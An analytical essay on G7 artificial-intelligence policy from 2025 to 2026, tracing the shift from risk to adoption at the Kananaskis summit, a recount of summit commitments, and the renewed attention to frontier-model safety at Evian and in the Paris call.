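- **Explorers** try out customised AI on a limited scale. They need computing power, good data and specialists.
- **Transformers** run most of the business with AI. They need frameworks for growing further and keeping the technology under control.

The Blueprint's example of a novice is a small coffee roaster that already sold online. It now uses ChatGPT to write product descriptions and marketing emails, improve its search ranking and analyse shipping costs. The owner has also asked the chatbot how to remove static from ground coffee. This firm might benefit a lot from a short course on checking the chatbot's figures, but a complicated incentive scheme for AI investment would do little for it. The Blueprint's example of a transformer, a biotech company that builds its own models to find drugs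 for rare diseases, would need the incentives more than the course.

The case studies are weak evidence that AI pays. The firms are anonymous, nearly all the stories are successes, and ISED doesn't give the cost of the projects. In one summary, a strawberry-picking robot harvests with 95% accuracy, but in the description below it, 95% is the accuracy with which the robot detects fruit, which is easier than picking it. The robot also cut labour costs by 30%, which fits poorly with ISED's advice to help workers see AI as enhancing their roles rather than replacing them.

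The G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)* grew out of an online workshop in July 2025. The workshop and a follow-up survey drew more than 260 participants from 26 countries. They most often named three of the Hiroshima principles as hard for small firms to apply: assessing risks before use, watching for problems afterwards, and adopting technical standards. Under the toolkit's advice on watching for problems, a firm with a customer-service chatbot should monitor its answers. If the chatbot keeps giving wrong information or people can divert it to other purposes, the firm may need to work with the developer on a fix.

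This is sensible, but a shop with six employees has little power over a large developer. The toolkit's suggestion to choose suppliers that someone has already vetted is probably more practical, and Canada's public list of approved AI suppliers is one place to find them. The toolkit also suggests reading the reports the OECD publishes under its framework to see how other organisations handle risk.

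### What governments funded and used

In ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, each member lists "existing and planned" investments that fit the Roadmap, some of which predate it. Canada lists C$174 million over three years for programmes that help small firms adopt AI and bring research to market. It also lists C$925.6 million from its 2025 budget for computing capacity and public-service adoption, C$800 million of which it had already set aside. Germany counts spending since 2018. Britain's £2 billion supports a plan from January 2025, five months before Kananaskis, and the EU's €200 billion InvestAI initiative combines public and private money. The United States gives no sums and includes an executive order on childhood cancer.

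Some of these programmes fit the Roadmap's description. France's €24 million guarantee fund, for example, covers part of a bank's risk when it lends to a smaller firm for an AI project. But the list includes both existing and new funding, and covers research as well as adoption, so it can't show that the G7 caused any member to spend more.

The public-sector contest was tiny by comparison. Canada ran the labs online for two weeks, from 17 November to 1 December 2025, and offered up to C$100,000 in total, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge*. Entrants submitted more than 100 proposals. In March 2026 the organisers chose seven to receive up to C$10,000 each (*Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding*, 2026), for a total of at most C$70,000. Graduate students in Alberta won the under-29 category with ReadyFormAI, a tool to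 make digital government services more accessible, according to the University of Alberta's *UAlberta Computing Science Students Win G7 GovAI Challenge* (2026). Under the contest's terms, a G7 country might eventually deploy a winning idea, but when the organisers announced the awards, they named no country that had agreed to do so.

GAIN's other two products also appeared by the end of March 2026, three months after Canada's presidency had ended. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026) gives officials questions for five stages of a project, beginning with whether they could reuse an existing system. Officials would need a good catalogue to answer that, but the Government of Canada's *G7 AI Solution Directory* only links to registers and observatories that members already run. Canada's own entry is an early version of a register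 that describes AI systems its departments use or have used. These descriptions could help officials in other countries find Canadian colleagues to contact, but the register doesn't provide software that another government can install.

Work on talent exchange and support for developing countries also continued in 2026. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that places researchers with businesses, planned a call for proposals under the G7 talent exchange, partly to gauge interest. For developing countries, the most concrete result is the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which connects African innovators with G7 partners and offers them help with computing power. Italy designed the hub with the UN Development Programme during its 2024 presidency and launched it in June 2025.

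It is not yet known whether any of this made small firms use more AI, because the OECD's latest adoption figures are for 2025 and the Blueprint came out only in December of that year.

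## Did the G7 turn from risk to adoption?

Nobody disputes that in 2025 the G7 published far more about spreading AI than about controlling it. Observers disagree about what that meant.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, a paper for the G7 Research Group, writes that the leaders at Kananaskis deliberately moved the emphasis from AI's risks to its "present and potential rewards", which he presents as Canadian leadership. Marconi, also writing in December 2025, sees continuity from Japan's presidency through Italy's to Canada's. She argues that the G7 had begun to put its principles into practice after years of defining them, and she advised France to continue that work.

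Other writers saw a retreat from safety. In *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion*, a Politico report from the summit, Haeck, Djuric and Verhelst (2025) called the leaders' statement "a break with the past" and noted that the draft mentioned the Code of Conduct only once. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) objected that the leaders worried about power grids and about countries missing out on AI, but left out dangers such as deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological weapons. He feared that governments would have no institutions ready if such dangers became serious.

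Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, listed some easy steps the leaders could have taken, including joint research on testing models, coordinated company disclosure that builds on the Code, and sharing intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. In their view, no member would have lost its competitive advantage by taking these steps.

Kirton and the critics describe much the same event but judge it differently. Marconi disagrees with them about whether there was a break at all, a question the G7's own texts can help settle.

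### Counting the commitments

Researchers at the G7 Research Group break each summit text into separate commitments and count them. By Kirton's count, the leaders made 24 commitments on AI at Charlevoix in 2018, and 21 of them (88%) dealt with risks. At Kananaskis, only 8 of 47 (17%) did. He also gives the Kananaskis total as 49 and lists 48 in his appendix, but the share is 16% or 17% with any of these totals.

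The Charlevoix figure is a bigger problem. Kirton put all but three of the Charlevoix commitments in his risk category, yet the leaders promised there to encourage small firms to use AI, support training in AI skills and involve women in creating the technology. He must have counted several promises of this kind as commitments on risk. He didn't count a similar promise made at Kananaskis, to encourage girls to study science. Kraus includes Charlevoix among the early G7 texts that generally concentrated on AI's benefits. Some of the fall from 88% to 17% therefore probably comes from how Kirton counted.

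Charlevoix is also too early a starting point for judging whether Canada changed course after Italy's presidency. Kirton doesn't compare Apulia with Kananaskis, but his published lists of commitments allow it. The simplest test is to count the commitments that contain the word "risk". Five of the 25 AI commitments from Apulia do, including the promise to work towards a "shared understanding of risk management", while none of the 48 from Kananaskis does.

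Apulia, however, is the exception on this test. None of the six AI commitments that Kirton lists for the 2023 Hiroshima summit contains the word "risk" either, even though that summit started the process that led to the Code. At Charlevoix, the word occurs only in phrases about people "at risk" of being left behind or left out.

A broader rule would also count safeguards and harms that the leaders described in other words. The eight Kananaskis commitments that Kirton labelled as recognising risks refer to things such as privacy, security, human rights and "negative externalities". About 11 Apulia commitments would count under the same rule. An even broader rule would also count every commitment that refers to the Hiroshima process or its Code, such as Apulia's plan for a brand and Kananaskis's promise to publicise the Reporting Framework.

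| A commitment counts if it | Apulia, 2024 (25 commitments) | Kananaskis, 2025 (48 commitments) |
|---|---|---|
| contains the word "risk" | 5 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| also recognises a harm or safeguard in other words | about 11 (44%) | 8 (17%) |
| also refers to the Hiroshima process or the Code | about 13 (52%) | 13 (27%) |

With a broader definition of a risk commitment, the difference between the two summits in the number of such commitments shrinks, but the difference in their share of all commitments stays between 20 and 27 percentage points. Under the broadest definition, the leaders made as many risk commitments at Kananaskis as in Apulia, but almost three times as many other commitments. Some of those other commitments are repeats, because the annex on small firms restates promises from the main statement.

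### What the leaders stopped saying

The wording of the commitments is better evidence of a change than their number, because a count treats all commitments as equal. The leaders' promise at Kananaskis to "raise awareness" of the Reporting Framework requires much less of governments than the promise at Apulia to deepen coordination between their AI institutes.

The G7 leaders wrote of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in Apulia and of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI in Kananaskis. In the Kananaskis statement, "safe" appears only in the title of Italy's action plan on AI at work, and "safety", as Kraus noted, doesn't appear at all. "Risks" appears once, where the leaders acknowledge that developing countries fear disruption and exclusion.

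The change from "safe" to "secure" matters because the words cover different problems, both of which the Code addresses. Security is mainly about attackers, such as a criminal who steals a model or uses one to break into a bank. Safety also covers harm that nobody intended, such as a model that pursues a goal its developers never gave it.

The leaders also dropped the pledge on interoperability that the G7 had made at Trento, in Apulia and at Cernobbio. When G7 ministers met in Montréal that December, they introduced their priorities as "economic competitiveness and prosperity".

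Kirton's reading fits the texts better than Marconi's, at least for the leaders, who chose a different subject and left the unfinished work on risk to officials and the OECD. Marconi is right that adoption wasn't a new subject, since Italy had commissioned work on the use of AI by small firms and public bodies. Work on risk also continued outside the summits. The OECD opened the Reporting Framework in February 2025, a month into Canada's presidency. But this continuity doesn't explain why the leaders dropped interoperability, which business groups wanted and which would have been easy to repeat.

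### Why the language changed

The most common explanation is the change of government in Washington. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, said the G7 had built its Code heavily on promises that companies made to President Biden, so President Trump's officials had little reason to feel attached to it. In their AI Action Plan, published a month after Kananaskis, they complained about vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas.

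The disagreement had become public at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against heavy regulation. The EU, the African Union and 62 countries accepted the summit's final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to Kirton, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Both governments also dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

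This is good evidence of what the American government wanted, but not of what its negotiators did at Kananaskis. Neither Kraus nor Haeck and colleagues report that the Americans removed anything from the AI statement. The draft that Politico's reporters saw already had the sentence about "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" that the leaders adopted. If someone deleted "safe", they did so before that draft, but Canada, which led the drafting, may never have included it.

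The nearest thing to direct evidence is Canada's decision to drop a statement on Ukraine after American resistance, which Ljunggren reported for Reuters. Canadian officials therefore knew that disputed language could prevent them from issuing a whole text. The members had split over AI in Paris in February, but four months later they all signed "AI for Prosperity". Marconi calls this agreement a "digital exception" at a summit that produced no communiqué. One likely reason the members agreed is that the drafters avoided the issues that had divided them in Paris, though this is an inference.

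The leaders' statement on quantum technologies, issued the same day, supports this. In it they promised to "manage risks", increase understanding of those risks and promote interoperability. The American delegation evidently had no general objection to such words, so something about AI in particular kept them out of the AI statement.

Some causes were older than Trump's return and American pressure, since European governments were already wary of strict rules. Kraus points out that in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and asked for voluntary self-regulation, so that European companies could compete. France had proposed extending the act to such models only 18 months earlier. Kraus connects France's reversal to the rise of the French developer Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been France's secretary of state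 for digital affairs. Italy took over the G7 presidency soon after this dispute and made a voluntary questionnaire its main AI project.

Competition with China probably pushed in the same direction. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which alarmed American investors and politicians. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else, including the other six G7 countries. He suggests that governments in this position may fear that caution will put them even further behind. This is plausible, but the leaders didn't mention China in their AI statement.

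Another explanation, from Shamir and Khullar, is that AI was improving so fast that governments began to compete for its benefits. If so, an alarming enough model might make them cooperate on risk again, and something like that happened in 2026.

### Evian and the return of risk

The change was visible before the leaders met, when the G7 digital ministers, in Paris on 29 May 2026, listed secure AI as their first priority and adoption by smaller firms as their second. They acknowledged that people could misuse AI to hack or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also continued Canada's work with a tool that helps small firms assess how ready they are for AI.

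The ministers praised the revised Reporting Framework as a way to bring more "coherence" to how organisations assess and report risks. They planned talks with the OECD and an international network of government AI institutes on making risk-assessment frameworks comparable. Comparable assessments would provide much of what Italy meant by interoperability, though the ministers didn't use that word.

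In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) writes that two events made the leaders' summit at Evian from 15 to 17 June more important. First, Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, showed governments how vulnerable their own systems were. Then, days before the summit, the US government restricted access to the most advanced American models.

Accounts of that restriction differ. Kirton describes an executive order that barred people connected to other countries, including G7 members. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) says that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models on national security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. In both accounts, a US government decision cut off America's closest allies. This is a serious risk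 for governments that want their firms to adopt AI, and neither the Code nor the Adoption Roadmap addresses it.

The leaders issued no successor to "AI for Prosperity". Macron listed nine statements at the close of the summit, none of them mainly about AI (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on the subject. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and "potential risks", and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information about frontier models (the most capable ones). They did not mention the Hiroshima process, the Reporting Framework or making national AI rules work together.

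Bitter says the leaders reached a broader agreement on sharing data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The quotation comes from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), where the purpose is to measure how AI and algorithms affect the safety of people under 18, not to test frontier models in general.

The more ambitious ideas came up in a closing session with company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Macron announced plans for a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and expected ministers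 to finish the work in September.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted an international forum on standards for testing models, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, thought standards were the most realistic thing to agree on. Others were more sceptical, especially about whether the United States would take charge of writing the standards, since most leading Western developers are American. Arthur Mensch of Mistral said that "we still need to be very wary".

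Common testing standards would be a form of interoperability, and Kirton linked the two when he argued that large technology firms wanted to avoid eight different sets of national rules. The trusted partners scheme would instead govern who may use a model, and countries could join it without changing how they regulate AI.

### From Evian to the Paris call

AI safety came up again in September, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about an organisation to tackle it, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). A year earlier, his government had made adoption the G7's priority.

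Finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on the risks AI poses to a closely connected financial system. In such exercises, officials rehearse their response to an imagined crisis. Officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The exercises follow from the leaders' request at Evian, but they would prepare banks and regulators for an AI incident and place no demands on AI developers.

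The digital ministers came closest to the original Hiroshima agenda. They met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. The fullest account is the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which is based on the Japanese government's provisional translation. Although its title refers to security, the statement covers a safety problem as well as misuse by attackers, namely unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. Ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release.

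France also wrote that members needed a coordinated and converging approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. It named the Reporting Framework among the existing work members could use, along with the OECD's working group on AI governance and the international standards bodies. This gives the framework a possible role in government decisions, which it had lacked. But France didn't explain how anyone would use the reports, and answers that companies update once a year are of little help in an emergency.

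The ministers considered a high-level group dedicated to AI emergencies, but did not decide to create it. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the problem, in separate digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy tracks. The new group would connect them if a model suddenly caused serious trouble.

Governments that wanted firmer promises acted outside the G7. On 9 November, six of them signed the Paris call, along with ten companies and several research and advocacy groups. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the Reporting Framework. They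 cited the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork and described their aim as "safe adoption", which combines the risk and adoption agendas.

Canada and France were the only G7 countries among the first signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the American government did not.
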